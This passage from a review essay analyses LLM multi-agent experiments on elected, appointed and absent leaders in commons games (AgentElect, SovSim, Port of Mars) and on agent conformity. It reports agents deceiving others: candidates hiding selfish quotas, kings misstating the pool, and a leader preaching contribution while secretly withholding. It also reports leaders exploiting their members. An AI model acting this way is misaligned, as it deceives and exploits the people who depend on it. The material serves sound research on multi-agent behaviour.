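| Elected, balanced | 179.44 | 3.90 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Elected, lean-altruistic | 185.50 | 5.60 | 90% | 0.91 |
| Elected, lean-competitive | 170.70 | 3.90 | 50% | 0.72 |
| **Elected, average** | **178.55** | **4.47** | **63%** | **0.79** |
| Fixed prosocial | 220.62 | 5.80 | 90% | 0.97 |
| Fixed altruistic | 181.90 | 5.20 | 80% | 0.90 |
| Fixed individualistic | 165.10 | 3.20 | 40% | 0.76 |
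| Fixed competitive | 101.20 | 1.10 | 0% | 0.78 |
| **Fixed, average** | **167.20** | **3.83** | **53%** | **0.85** |
| **No leader** | **118.09** | **1.90** | **0%** | **0.76** |

On average, groups with elected leaders did 7% better than groups with fixed leaders, but groups with a fixed prosocial leader did 24% better than the elected average. Groups with a fixed competitive leader did worse than groups with no leader, and their lake usually collapsed in the first round.

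The fixed average gives all four characters equal weight, which arbitrarily assumes that each is equally likely to be appointed leader. Without the competitive leader, the fixed average rises to 189.2, higher than the elected average. Elections would have the higher average only if the chance of appointing a competitive leader were above about 12%, assuming the other three were equally likely to be chosen otherwise.

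The advantage of an election over an appointment therefore depends on how bad the appointed leader might be. An experimenter who can reliably pick a prosocial leader has little reason to hold elections in this fishery. Groups with fixed prosocial leaders had higher average welfare than groups with elected leaders in seven of the eight settings, although in one of those seven the difference was less than a ton. Faulkner and colleagues argue more modestly that elections reduce the risk of a group being stuck with a bad leader when nobody knows the candidates' values in advance. That seems right, since the candidates who valued the group's reward usually won.

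The comparison with a fixed prosocial leader is also somewhat unfair to elections, because losing candidates stayed in the group and kept fishing, while a fixed prosocial leader led only neutral agents. In balanced GPT-4o groups, the competitive candidate took an average of 11.5 tons a round, nearly twice the sustainable share.

Small samples add further uncertainty. The balanced groups' average has a margin of ±22.42 tons, roughly the standard error of an average over ten runs. Combining such margins across the seven kinds of group with a leader gives a standard error of about 14 tons for the 11-ton gap between elected and fixed leaders. Results from this setting alone therefore can't show that elected leaders do better than fixed ones, but the 60-ton gap between elected and leaderless groups is nearly four times its standard error. Faulkner and colleagues report a margin of only ±1.36 for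 the elected average, but it reflects differences between the three mixes' averages and leaves out variation between runs.

### Twenty agents and too much restraint

With twenty agents, each can sustainably take only 2.5 tons from a full lake at average growth, so a catch that would be fairly cautious in a group of eight can easily be too large. If each of the twenty takes 5 tons, they empty the lake at once. Every leaderless 20-agent run ended after the first harvest.

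Leaders helped a great deal here. Under the truthful prompt, groups with elected leaders lasted 5.6 rounds and caught 161 tons, while groups with fixed leaders lasted 3.4 rounds and caught 131. Elected groups caught 23% more, compared with 18% more in GPT-4.1 groups of eight. Under the deceptive prompt, they caught 14% more, compared with 9% in the GPT-4.1 groups.

The mix of candidates mattered even more. Truthful lean-competitive groups caught 207 tons, and all ten runs reached the sixth round. Lean-altruistic groups lasted five rounds on average but caught only 117 tons. Their agents each took about 1.2 tons per round, less than half of what a full lake could support.

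Groups of eight GPT-4.1 agents showed the same pattern. Truthful lean-altruistic groups survived every run but caught less than leaderless groups did, 122 tons compared with 153. The leaderless groups reached the sixth round in 30% of runs.

Under the deceptive prompt, lean-altruistic groups of twenty failed in the opposite way, by overfishing. They lasted 1.5 rounds on average and caught 104 tons, with prosocial candidates taking 5.9 tons a round and individualistic ones 11. But for GPT-4o and Gemini, the lean-altruistic mix had the highest welfare of the three elected mixes under both prompts. Having more altruistic candidates therefore did not consistently help or harm these groups.

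Faulkner and colleagues note that less altruistic leaders also did better in an earlier simulation called Port of Mars. Its researchers thought selfish leaders might be better at pressing others to contribute. A different explanation, under-fishing, fits the truthful GPT-4.1 runs better.

### Who got the fish

Groups with elected leaders were less equal than groups with a fixed prosocial leader. In the truthful GPT-4o runs, elected groups had an average equality score of 0.79, compared with 0.97 for the fixed-leader groups. Faulkner and colleagues call this an "Equality Paradox" and attribute it to the variety of characters in elected groups, where competitive candidates took large catches and altruists sometimes took almost nothing.

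Voting probably did not cause this inequality. The elected groups included agents instructed to outdo the others, while the groups with a fixed prosocial leader did not. Among the elected groups, equality was 0.91 in the lean-altruistic mix and 0.72 in the lean-competitive mix, although both held elections every round. Equality in the leaderless groups was 0.76, slightly below the elected average.

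### Other explanations for the gain

The three leadership conditions differ in more than how the leader got the job.

| | Elected leader | Fixed leader | No leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with assigned values | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Agendas per round | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Plan before the first harvest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leader's report | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leader can change between rounds | Yes | No | Not applicable |

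Timing could explain much of the gap between elected and leaderless groups, since only agents with a leader read a plan before the first harvest. In the leaderless groups of twenty, the lake was empty before the first discussion was due, so at that size the test compares agents who read a plan with agents who never communicated. A much fairer baseline would let leaderless agents talk before the first harvest.

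The instructions for writing an agenda may give groups with leaders another advantage. In those instructions, the overall goal is for the community to survive by fishing sustainably, and to share a large catch fairly. In the general instructions, which every agent reads, each agent's only goal is to maximize its own long-run income. Leaderless agents never write an agenda, so they never see the more cooperative goal.

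Faulkner and colleagues' theory also suggests that a shared plan might be enough. They prove that the fishery is a social dilemma by comparing four long-run payoffs:

- R, for each agent when everyone fishes sustainably
- P, for each agent when everyone overfishes
- T, for an agent that overfishes while others hold back
- S, for an agent that holds back while others overfish

Any persistent overfishing eventually destroys the lake, so in the paper's proof an agent that overfishes while the others hold back (T) gets only slightly more than it would if everyone overfished (P), and an agent that holds back while the others overfish (S) gets slightly less. Agents get the most when everyone holds back (R), because the lake then lasts indefinitely. An agent that trusted the others to hold back would therefore do best by holding back too, so the main reason to overfish is fear that the others will.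 Anything that makes agents expect restraint from each other could solve this problem, whether or not they voted for it. But the proof assumes an unlimited future, and in a six-round run an agent could still gain by overfishing near the end.

A version of the study for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, is titled *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Self-Organizing Leadership*. Its abstract credits "structured leadership" with the improvement in welfare and survival. The comparison with leaderless groups supports that description better than a claim about elections, although it can't separate the leader's effect from the plan's.

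### Experiments that would isolate the vote

The most useful addition would be a lottery in which the software picks one of the four candidates as leader each round. This would separate the effect of the vote from the other effects of having a leader.

The published results allow a rough estimate of such a lottery's effect. In a balanced group, it would pick each character a quarter of the time. In a lean-altruistic group, it would pick a prosocial candidate half the time, an altruistic one a quarter of the time, and an individualistic one a quarter of the time. The estimates below assume that each winner produces the same welfare as a fixed leader of that character, and compare the lottery with the elections for GPT-4o under the truthful prompt.

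| Mix of candidates | Estimated welfare with a lottery | Welfare with an election |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 167.2 | 179.4 |
| Lean-altruistic | 197.1 | 185.5 |
| Lean-competitive | 163.0 | 170.7 |

Elections do better in two mixes and worse in one, with an average advantage of less than 2%. Across all eight settings, the average advantage is about 11%, and elections do better in 19 of the 24 comparisons. This is some evidence that choosing the leader by vote helps, but by much less than 55%.

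The estimate could be too high or too low because it relies on fixed-leader groups, which have no losing candidates. Competitive losers overfish, which makes elections look worse than they are. Altruistic losers take less than their share, which may help the lake survive but can reduce the total catch. The estimate also leaves out the effect of changing leaders between rounds.

To test whether a plan is enough by itself, the researchers could show leaderless agents the winning agendas from an elected run, without naming an author or mentioning a vote. A plan might well be enough, since a single added sentence was enough for GPT-4o-mini in Curvo and colleagues' rerun of GovSim. But random regrowth makes AgentElect harder, so the agenda might need updating every round.

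Leaderless groups could also include the same four characters as elected groups, but as ordinary members. At present, an elected group may do better or worse because half of its eight members have unusual values. This change would show how much of the difference between the two kinds of group comes from who is in them.

It is also unclear whether agents in fixed-leader groups know that they didn't elect their leader. In a sample memory log from a run with a fixed prosocial leader, Julia, an agent named Luke has the entry "I voted for Julia." We can't tell from one log how often this happened, but if agents in these groups regularly read such entries, they may have thought that they had elected their leader, and the experiment would not test whether a vote makes leadership more legitimate. A test like Dal Bó and colleagues' would keep the leader and the agenda the same, and tell some groups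 that they had elected the leader and others that the experimenter had appointed it.

The code for AgentElect is open source, so other researchers could add these conditions without building a new simulation.

### Would newer models need a leader?

The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 series. Faulkner and colleagues strongly advise repeating the study on any newer model before using that model in practice. They warn that agents may base decisions on invented facts, collude or manipulate the process of government. They also suggest giving voters more varied values and enforcing the group's rules to some degree. No one appears to have published a repeat of the comparison between elected, fixed and absent leaders on newer models.

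A replication might find a smaller benefit because leaderless groups would do better. In Borah's leaderless game, GPT-5 and o3 agents took exactly the sustainable amount, which leaves a leader very little to improve. However, that game is easier than AgentElect because the stock always doubles and an agent gives up little by taking less. An agent that takes $3 from the pool gains 1 point for its catch but loses 0.75 points from its share of the remaining pool.

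Without a leader, GPT-4o survived every run in Borah's game and in GovSim's fishery, but none in AgentElect. How much the model seems to need a leader can therefore depend on group size, resource regrowth and rewards.

Newer models may also make less trustworthy leaders. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and the larger GPT-6 Sol in groups of thirty agents. Leaders volunteer rather than being elected, and other agents can join a leader's group to share a fixed cost. A leader can exploit its members for private gain, and members who notice can leave.

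A member's threat to leave works better in small groups. If three agents share a cost of 60, each pays 20, and losing one member raises the leader's cost to 30. In a group of ten, losing one member raises it only from 6 to about 6.7, so the leader has much less reason to treat any one member well. In the simulations, groups repeatedly grew, were exploited, lost members and formed again.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that Luna and Sol were about equally willing to lead, but when both models faced the same decisions, Sol began exploiting its members more often than Luna did. Members of an AgentElect group can vote out a bad leader but can't leave the lake. Voting out a greedy leader before the fish run out could matter more with a model like Sol than it did with the models Faulkner and colleagues tested.

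## How the agents vote and which candidates win

Voting out greedy leaders only works if voters can recognize them. In AgentElect, each vote and the reason for it are a model's answer to a prompt containing the rules of the fishery, the voter's recent memories and the shuffled agendas.

The four voters in a group of eight share a model and have no assigned values, so their first-round prompts differ only in the voter's name and the order of the agendas.

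### Candidates who valued the group usually won

Faulkner and colleagues report that prosocial and altruistic candidates received 3 to 4 votes per round in balanced groups, while competitive candidates often received none. Because there were only four voters, this figure is probably the combined total for both types. Random voting would have given them two votes on average.

The voters' favourite candidate varied by model. GPT-4o voters often chose the altruist in balanced groups. GPT-4.1 voters preferred prosocial candidates in the early rounds, and altruists gained support later. In lean-competitive groups, the one prosocial candidate generally had the largest average vote share.

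Gemini 2.5 Flash was the main exception. Its voters sometimes gave the individualistic candidate serious support, particularly under the deceptive prompt. This looks like a mistake, because individualistic leaders did the most damage under that prompt. Gemini groups with a fixed individualistic leader caught 222 tons under the truthful prompt, almost as much as with a prosocial leader, but only 133 tons under the deceptive prompt, compared with 211 with a prosocial leader.

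### Good policy or cooperative wording

Vote share and the lake's survival had a correlation of about 0.85 across the experiment, which Faulkner and colleagues take as a sign of "Voter Rationality". But the correlation could be this strong even if the voters did not understand sustainable fishing. The same persona prompt shapes both what a candidate writes and how much it catches, so competitive candidates write selfish agendas and also overfish. A voter that disliked selfish language would pick mostly the same leaders as one that calculated the sustainable share.

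The published agendas make selfish candidates very easy to spot, and give voters a clearer warning than real deceivers usually do. Candidates are told to keep their values private, yet one individualistic candidate lists "Maximize Personal Gain" as its first principle and plans to set the other fishermen against each other. Under the deceptive prompt, another writes that it will "establish a quota system that appears fair but subtly favors me".

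In one sample election, the altruist Julia won three votes and the prosocial Kate won one. All four voters rejected the other two candidates for putting personal gain first. Julia's supporters mostly praised her more detailed and structured plan, while Kate's supporter valued transparency. None of the four voters checked whether a plan would leave enough fish to refill the lake. The altruistic and prosocial plans may also have differed little, since two other sample agendas, one of each type, use the same example of 40 tons split equally among eight agents.

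These voters can evidently reject a candidate that announces selfish aims, but it is much less clear that they can recognize a good catch limit. One test would be to give them two agendas that are identical except for the catch limit, 5 tons in one and 12 in the other. From the second round on, voters also have reports and discussions to draw on, so another test would be to put a competitive candidate's name on an altruist's agenda and see whether voters turn against the candidate once they learn about its catches.

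If every voter runs on the same model, one well-written deceptive agenda might win all the votes. This may be harder if the voters run on different models, because the agenda would have to mislead each one.

### Losing candidates stayed in the conversation

Faulkner and colleagues also measured influence by counting who mentioned whom in the discussions. An agent gains a point when another agent's message refers to it by name, and a further point when that agent calls on it to speak next. From these points they calculated three scores:

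- **Degree** is the total number of points an agent receives.
- **Betweenness** is how often an agent forms a link in the shortest chain between two others, with frequent contact counting as a short distance.
- **Importance** gives more weight to mentions by agents that are themselves often mentioned.

In balanced groups, prosocial candidates had an average degree score of 82.6, compared with 63.4 for competitive candidates. Neither this difference nor the differences in betweenness were statistically significant. In lean-competitive groups, individualists scored 0.37 to 0.44 on importance, significantly higher than the prosocial candidates that usually beat them in elections. Faulkner and colleagues call this a "Losing Voice" effect and conclude that self-interested agents remain influential after losing.

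However, a mention can be a complaint, so an agent could score as influential because it overfished. In one message, the leader Kate questioned Jack about its 10-ton catch, named Emma, and called on Jack to speak next. That message adds two points to Jack's score and one to Emma's.

The GPT-4o discussion in which Jack persuaded the leader to set a higher quota is better evidence of influence. Jack is the individualistic candidate in the published balanced groups with labelled characters. If he was also that candidate here, a losing candidate changed the winner's policy within one conversation.

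### Cooperation scores from another model

To study how leaders argue, Faulkner and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify GPT-4o leaders' discussion messages. The cooperation score is the share of a leader's messages that Gemini classified as cooperative. Gemini also sorted the leaders' persuasion into logical arguments, emotional appeals and appeals to character or credibility.

| Leader's character | Cooperation, truthful | Cooperation, deceptive | Emotional appeals, truthful | Emotional appeals, deceptive |
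|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Prosocial | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Individualistic | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Competitive | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Prosocial and altruistic leaders scored about twice as high on cooperation as the other two types. Under the truthful prompt, they made more emotional appeals, while self-interested leaders relied more on logical arguments. Under the deceptive prompt, however, prosocial leaders made fewer emotional appeals than competitive leaders.

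Three other models largely agreed with Gemini's classifications, with an average agreement score of 0.85 out of 1 for cooperation. The labels are therefore consistent, but the models could share a bias. The scheme also counts appeals to reputation and social norms as cooperative, and arguments about maximizing payoffs as uncooperative. A leader who correctly argued that restraint would earn everyone more money might therefore score lower.

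The scores suggest that a leader's assigned character shows strongly in its wording, which would help voters who judge candidates by tone. They can't explain the election results directly, though, because they come from runs with fixed leaders and cover discussions, whereas a first-round voter has read only agendas.

### How easily agents follow a majority

The jury theorem may fail for copies of one model because the voters share mistakes or copy each other. In AgentElect, voters don't see each other's ballots, which limits copying within an election, but they remember past winners and discussions.

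In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) measured copying in six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. To find which words each model favoured, they had it fill a blank in a sentence 100 times. The model then chose between words, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

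When the model sometimes produced that word itself, one other participant raised the word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points on average. Ten participants raised it by 49 points, only slightly more than five did. The effect was about zero when the word's meaning was very different from that of the model's favourite. With ten participants, the average increase for plausible words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

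Filling in a blank is a much narrower task than choosing a leader. If elections work similarly, though, news of an early lead could easily sway voters choosing between Julia and Kate but would do little for a candidate they already consider unacceptable. Copies of the same model would all be about equally easy to sway. A mixed group might include some voters who are harder to sway, though every model in the study conformed to some degree.

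How an agent votes can also depend on who the other voters are. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without group labels, models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another.

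These averages include groups defined by arbitrary colours and groups that separated humans from AIs. When the labels named model families, conformity was 16.4% when the majority came from the model's own family and 6.9% when it came from another. Only the second figure differed significantly from the 13.3% baseline. If agents know which models the others run on, they may therefore be less likely to follow a mistaken majority from another family in a mixed group than a mistaken majority in a group of copies.

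But mixing models also has a risk, because a lone dissenter from a different model could make an agent more likely to repeat its own group's mistake. When one peer from another group gave the correct answer, conformity to the model's own mistaken group rose to 21.4%. Asking models to reason before answering removed most of the group effects, and it halved conformity to 6.7% when peers had no group labels. AgentElect asks voters to explain their choices and does not label agents by model, so these effects may be weaker there.

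### Agreement can grow without a good reason

A unanimous vote looks like strong evidence for the winner, but agents can also reach unanimity when neither option is better. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions at random. One agent at a time then read everyone else's opinion and chose again. For most models, the chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed

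P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, so m is 0.2. An agent with β = 1 chooses that opinion about 60% of the time, and one with β = 3 about 77% of the time. At β = 0, the choice is a coin toss.

Larger groups need a higher β to reach full agreement, roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 1.0 for eight agents and 3.5 for a thousand. For most models, β falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

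AgentElect's GPT-4o groups are far below that limit. With a running vote count and the chance to revise their ballots, they might well agree on a leader even if all the agendas were equally good. Two follow-up preprints suggest that the same tendency can lead models to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values, according to *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026). De Marzo's groups each used one model, so the limits for mixed groups are unknown. A mixed group's limit might depend heavily on how many members strongly follow the majority.

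In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found a different size effect when agents met only in pairs. At each meeting, two agents each named one of two words, earning 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. The researchers measured how likely each model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate large groups with less computation.

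GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African". Among groups that reached agreement, 59.9% settled on "African" with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with a hundred and about 100% with a thousand. Groups could also reverse their members' preferences. Individual Llama 3.1 agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

Adding more copies made the result more predictable but not more correct. In an election, testing one voter alone may therefore not reveal which candidate a group of its copies will settle on. Flint and colleagues did not mix models, but two of their four models settled on "her" and the other two on "his", so the outcome in a mixed group could depend on its mix of models.

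In De Marzo's study, larger groups struggled to agree, while in Flint's they became more certain. These results are compatible because the agents had different information. De Marzo's agents saw the whole group's opinions, as voters do after a poll, while Flint's knew only what their recent partners had chosen. A repeated election with public totals is closer to De Marzo's design.

### Polls change votes

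In *PoliticalSim*, Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of public vote totals in an election. They gave 100 voters different incomes, backgrounds and opinions, and seven candidates different economic policies. The voters cast a ballot, saw the totals and voted again. The researchers ran ten elections with each of four models, using a single model for all the voters in each election.

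They used the effective number of candidates, which is one divided by the sum of the squared vote shares, to measure how widely the votes were spread. An even split between two candidates gives 2, and an 80–20 split gives about 1.5.

| Model | One winner, before poll | One winner, after poll | Proportional seats, before poll | Proportional seats, after poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.89 | 2.45 | 2.99 | 2.56 |
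| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.61 | 1.48 | 4.84 | 2.44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.22 | 2.27 | 4.40 | 2.20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2.59 | 1.80 | 2.95 | 2.15 |

When only one candidate can win, it can make sense for a voter whose favourite has no chance to switch to the leading candidate they prefer. Nearly all the Qwen and Gemma voters that switched in single-winner elections did so for this reason. Llama voters tended to move towards popular candidates whatever the number of seats.

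Votes also became more concentrated under proportional representation, where supporting a smaller party wastes far fewer votes, which suggests that strategy isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers withheld the poll, the Llama figure stayed at around 4, so most of its drop came from seeing the poll totals. The instructions for single-winner elections warned about wasted votes and named the likely winner, which may have encouraged strategic switching. However, removing individual parts of this advice generally made little difference.

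The first ballots show that copies of one model can vote differently if they have different circumstances and opinions, but AgentElect's voters lack that variety. A poll can remove much of the disagreement among voters, and remembering last month's winner might have a similar but weaker effect in AgentElect. In an election with voters running on different models, those running on Llama could turn a small lead among the other voters into a large one.

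### Alliances among copies and mixed models

Agents may also vote for those who voted for them. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents faced legal dilemmas about AI. Each agent proposed a law, argued for it and voted for one proposal, possibly its own. A winning proposal earned its author 10 points. The researchers compared groups of five copies of one model with groups of ten different models, over five rounds per dilemma.

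Agents playing with copies of themselves returned a vote they had received in the previous round 45% of the time, compared with 16% in mixed groups. They changed their vote between rounds 43% of the time, compared with 72% in mixed groups. Some models mostly voted for their own proposals when playing with copies. Llama 2 agents did so 87% of the time, while no model in mixed groups did so more than 44% of the time.

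These rates depend partly on group size. Agents voting at random would return a vote 20% of the time in a group of five and 10% in a group of ten. They would change their vote 80% of the time in the smaller group and 90% in the larger one. Group size may therefore account for some of the gap in returned votes, but it can't easily explain the large gap in vote changes. It could also explain nearly all of the reported difference in how often the first proposer's law prevailed, which was 25% of runs with copies and 12% with mixed models.

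Returned votes also don't prove that agents formed alliances, because two agents that like each other's proposals would produce the same pattern. Still, votes among copies were more stable, which could help a good leader stay in office or make a bad one harder to remove. AgentElect avoids the most obvious problem, candidates supporting themselves or trading votes with each other, by not letting candidates vote.

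In the mixed groups, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of 120 rounds, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each. Hota and Jokinen attribute such gaps to persuasive ability, although the winning laws may also have been better. If candidates in a fishery ran on different models, the candidate that writes best might win regardless of the catch limit it proposes.

### Checking whether the results survive small changes

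AgentElect's voting results depend heavily on how candidates describe themselves, and the researchers wrote the personas behind those descriptions. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tested such design choices in two types of simulation with four model families. Changing how the prompt represented an agent's persona shifted outcomes substantially in several settings, while other changes had smaller or more selective effects. Results from one model or configuration did not necessarily hold for another.

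*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should claim no more than robustness audits can support. It proposes checking choices about individual agents, their interactions and the system as a whole.

Agents preferred group-minded candidates in most of AgentElect's settings, though Gemini was a partial exception. A fuller audit would reword the four personas, put different models in one electorate, and include selfish candidates that hide their aims competently, since the selfish candidates in the published version mostly state their aims openly.

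## Appointed leaders and leaders with extra powers

A leader in AgentElect can propose a quota but can't enforce it, and has the same right to fish as everyone else. Other researchers have appointed leaders with far more power, or with only a title. Groups with these leaders often did no better than leaderless groups, and many did much worse.

### Four games with one pool

In May 2026, Borah introduced SovSim (Sovereignty over the Commons Simulation). Four agents running on the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. An ordinary agent takes between $0 and $30 a round, in multiples of $3. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses. Otherwise, the remaining money doubles, up to $120. The agents can't talk to each other, but they see a summary of earlier rounds.

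Each round, an agent earns a third of its own catch plus a quarter of what is left in the pool. The four games differ in when each agent moves and what the last agent may do.

- In the leaderless game, four "citizens" choose at the same time.
- In the boss game, three "workers" choose first. The boss sees what each of them took and then takes up to $30, the same limit as theirs.
- In the king game, three "peasants" choose first, and the king can then take everything that is left.
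- In the misreporting game, the king also sees the true size of the pool and announces a figure to the peasants before they choose. The figure can be false.

Suppose the pool is full and three peasants take $15 each, which leaves $75 for the king.

| | King takes $15 | King takes $66 |
|---|---|---|
| Left in the pool | $60 | $9 |
| Pool in the next round | $120 | $0 |
| King's points this round | 20 | 24.25 |
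| Each peasant's points this round | 20 | 7.25 |

By taking the larger catch, the king gains 4.25 extra points in the current round but loses about 20 points in every later round. A king that took $15 in all 12 rounds would earn 240 points, so even a completely selfish king should preserve the pool until the last round. The king then does best by taking everything, because no later rounds depend on the pool.

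GPT-4o's kings took about $15 to $20 a round, then about $75 in round 12, when one king wrote that "there is no need to consider sustainability or regeneration". Such a run counts as a success because the pool lasted until the final round. Many leaderless groups probably emptied the pool at the end too. Llama-3.3-70B, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash groups each earned 920 points in total, which is what four agents get if they take $15 each for eleven rounds and $30 each in the twelfth.

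GPT-4o-mini's kings were much more destructive. They took an average of $72.60 in the first round, which ended every run immediately. When Borah separately tested GPT-4o-mini's ability to pick a sustainable catch, it did so in all 50 questions, so bad arithmetic doesn't explain this. The prompts may have encouraged short-sightedness. They include a formula for "your payoff this month" and the number of months left, but no instruction to maximize the agent's total payoff over all the months.

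### Survival under a boss and a king

Borah ran each game five times with each of eleven models. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the last round.

| Model | No leader | Boss | King | King who may misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
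| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| **Average** | **95** | **65** | **27** | **13** |

The study's headline figure, a fall in survival of "up to 87.3%", is the average fall across the eleven models in the misreporting game. For seven of them, survival fell further, from 100% to 0%. In an abstract for ICML 2026, Borah gives 86.7%, the average for the first six models tested.

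Five runs per model is a small sample, and for some models it is effectively smaller. Borah set the models to always choose their most likely output, and Gemini's five runs with a king had identical main scores, so they amount to little more than one run. When Borah allowed more randomness, GPT-4o's survival rate under a king fell from 100% to 80%.

The cap on the boss's catch clearly helps groups last longer. In the six models that Borah compared directly, groups lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. The boss's group lasted longer in 22 of 30 matched pairs of runs, and the king's in only one.

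It is harder to explain why groups with a boss do worse than leaderless ones. The boss can't take more than a worker, and differs only in moving last, after seeing what the others did. Yet GPT-4o-mini's survival rate fell from 100% without a leader to 0% with a boss. The word "boss" could account for some of the drop. Borah found almost the same results after replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels, but tested this only in the king game and with two models.

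### The peasants also empty the pool

Across the eleven models, groups collapsed sooner when the leader took a larger share of what the others had left (the correlation between that share and survival time is −0.86). Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the resource. But part of the correlation is automatic, because a leader that takes everything ends the run immediately.

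GPT-5 is a good counterexample. Its bosses and kings took nearly the same share of what the others had left (37.3% and 37.5%), but groups with a boss always survived, while groups with a king never reached the end and lasted 3.8 rounds on average.

The difference seems to come mostly from the other three agents. GPT-5's boss took about $30 every round, but its workers took only about $9 each, and the total of $57 was low enough for the pool to refill. On those figures, the boss earned about 26 points a round and each worker about 19, so the workers kept the pool from running out by giving up part of their share.

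In the first round of the king game, GPT-5's king took $25.80 on average, less than the boss took, but its peasants took about $15.60 each. That amount is calculated from the published figure of $14.40 "left" by the peasants, which makes sense only as the unused part of each one's $30 limit. Together the four agents took about $73, well above the sustainable $60. Borah found that GPT-5 peasants often reasoned that cooperation was futile under a king with no limits. That reasoning also applies to a peasant in Cox and colleagues' game with people.

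A king can also rescue a group. In Gemini's runs, the peasants took more than their fair share in every round, but the king held back in all but one, and the pool survived. Because this king moved last, it could make up for the peasants' overfishing, an opportunity no citizen has in the leaderless game.

### Kings that lie about the stock

In the misreporting game, the kings in Borah's six main models announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Five of the six models mostly understated the pool. If the peasants believe a low figure, they take less and leave more for the king. The king's instructions nearly invite misreporting by stating that the announced value "does not need to match the true pool value". The peasants' instructions warn that the figure may be false.

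Lying affected how the money was divided more than how long it lasted. Compared with the ordinary king game, survival time fell by 0.7 rounds, which was not statistically significant. The king's share of what the others left rose by about nine percentage points, and payoffs became significantly less equal.

However, four of those six models never survived under an ordinary king, so lying could hardly lower their survival rate. Gemini, which Borah tested later and left out of this analysis, always survived under an ordinary king but never under one that could misreport. False information may therefore be much more dangerous than the average suggests for groups that would otherwise survive under a king.

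### Port of Mars, where the leader has only a title

Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, studied leaders with almost no formal power. They adapted Port of Mars, a game designed for people, to five agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The agents live in a settlement on Mars. The settlement's health starts at 100 points and falls by 25 each round. Every agent receives ten coins a round, which it can spend on the settlement's health, at one point per coin, or on resources for its personal goals. If health reaches zero, everyone dies and nobody wins. Otherwise, the agent with the most points from completed goals wins.

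A game lasts nine rounds, though the agents don't know this. Wear and tear takes 225 health points over that time, so the group must restore more than 125 to survive, which takes about three coins per agent per round. Random events such as dust storms can do further damage, and they occur more often when health is low. Agents can also choose "dirty" goals that earn points by harming the settlement.

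The five agents have social value orientations of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees, on the same scale as AgentElect's leaders. The most selfish agent spent about three coins a round on health and the most altruistic about seven. Without a leader, 81% of games ended in survival when the agents held a planning meeting each round, and 71% did when they couldn't talk.

Slumbers and colleagues then named one agent as leader in one of three ways:

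- Only the leader learns of its role, and it may tell the others.
- Everyone learns who the leader is.
- Everyone except the leader learns who the leader is.

Average survival, calculated from the published win rates, was about 67% when only the leader knew, 83% when everyone knew, and 67% when only the others knew. Slumbers and colleagues see this as support for the view that a recognized leader helps a community. But leaderless groups that could talk survived 81% of the time, so an openly announced leader made almost no difference, and a leader known to only part of the group seems to have lowered survival. The researchers ran 50 games per variant, and a survival rate from 50 games has a standard error of about six percentage points.

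### Why altruistic leaders did worse on Mars

Under all three ways of announcing the leader, groups survived less often when the leader was more altruistic. Groups with leaders at 30 and 60 degrees had the lowest survival rates. AgentElect found the opposite pattern, and its groups with a fixed competitive leader usually collapsed in the first round.

Slumbers and colleagues suggest two reasons. A selfish leader may urge the others to contribute while keeping its own coins. In one game, the leader at −15 degrees told the group that "the Port's health comes first", then privately planned to contribute a minimal amount. An altruistic leader already contributes nearly as much as it can, so giving it the title adds little.

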